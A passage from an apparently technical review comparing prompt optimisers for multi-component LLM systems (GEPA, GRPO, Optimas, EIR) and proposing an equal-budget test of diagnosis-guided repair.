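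Using the traces seems to reduce the number of runs needed. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each task, while GEPA used 6,871 on HotpotQA and fewer than 4,000 on average across six tasks. Most of GEPA's runs only checked candidate versions, and it learned from at most a few hundred. GEPA needs no component labels, though it can use them when a grader gives feedback after each search. Its instructions also worked on a different model. Those tuned for Qwen3 8B gave GPT-4.1 Mini a HotpotQA score of 65.7, higher than any rival optimiser achieved by tuning for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

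GEPA has an option that combines separately improved components from different versions of a system. Over six tasks, this option raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the loss to the timing of the merges. Improved components did not always make a better system, as the captioning study had already found. Optimas, another optimiser from 2025, addresses this problem by giving each component its own reward and keeping that reward aligned with the final score.

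None of these studies compares repair with and without diagnosis using equal resources. CausalFlow's baselines had less information and made fewer attempts, and the ChatDev redesigns had no set budget for another method to match. The comparison between EIR and the retry methods comes closest, because EIR usually scored higher with far fewer calls. But EIR also relies on a diagnosis, which its designers made once for a whole class of failures rather than for each question.

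GEPA would be convenient for running the missing test of whether knowing the faulty component leads to a better system. One version would keep changing components in rotation, and another would use a diagnostic tool to choose which component to change. Both would have the same total budget, with the tool's model calls and any human labels counted against the version that used them.
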